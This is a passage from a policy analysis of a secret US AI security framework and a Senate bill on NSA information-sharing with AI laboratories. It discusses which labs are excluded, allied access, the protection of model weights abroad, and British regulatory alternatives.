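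The Senate bill would at least make it safer for companies to talk to the NSA. Information they shared under the pilot programme would be exempt from public-records requests and would keep any trade-secret protection. This should encourage laboratories to report suspected thefts early, but the exemption would also make it harder for journalists and researchers to find out how often such thefts happen.

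### Companies and allies outside the circle

A laboratory that cannot read the secret part may be at a security and business disadvantage. The June framework has already drawn complaints about this. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the text published. The Senate bill would forbid the NSA to choose participants in a way that gives any company a commercial advantage. But it would also let the NSA consider how many cleared employees a company has and how mature its security is, and large companies will usually do better on both.

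Leaving out a small company without valuable weights matters less. The difficult case is a young laboratory whose models are nearly as good as the leaders' but whose security team has five people. A foreign intelligence service might well attack it first. A list of approved equipment would be more useful to the laboratory than a briefing.

Allied governments' access is also unclear. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody outside knew whether foreign governments could be among the trusted partners with early access to models. Conner also asked whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. Yet in their September advisory on distillation, the agencies called for information-sharing with "allied nations", as quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. A laboratory may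 keep copies of the same weights in several countries, so classified American requirements that cover only the American copy would leave the model unprotected elsewhere.

In Britain, a civilian regulator could oversee AI laboratories, as regulators already do in telecommunications and banking, with the NCSC advising it, if Parliament gave it the power. Its inspectors would check public rules, and only a few of them would need to know which rules were based on secret information. Another civilian body, the AI Security Institute, tests models and publishes some of its findings. It belongs to the ministry in charge of AI policy. In the United States, by contrast, the NSA's director decides which models are covered.

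British security vetting also depends more on how long someone has lived in the country than on citizenship, though some posts are reserved for British nationals. That would help a London laboratory with an international staff. The NSA and the NCSC routinely share intelligence, so the NSA could pass on a warning about the flawed component, and the NCSC could brief cleared employees in London. France and South Korea are outside Five Eyes, so a laboratory in Paris or Seoul would depend on what the Americans chose to tell its government.
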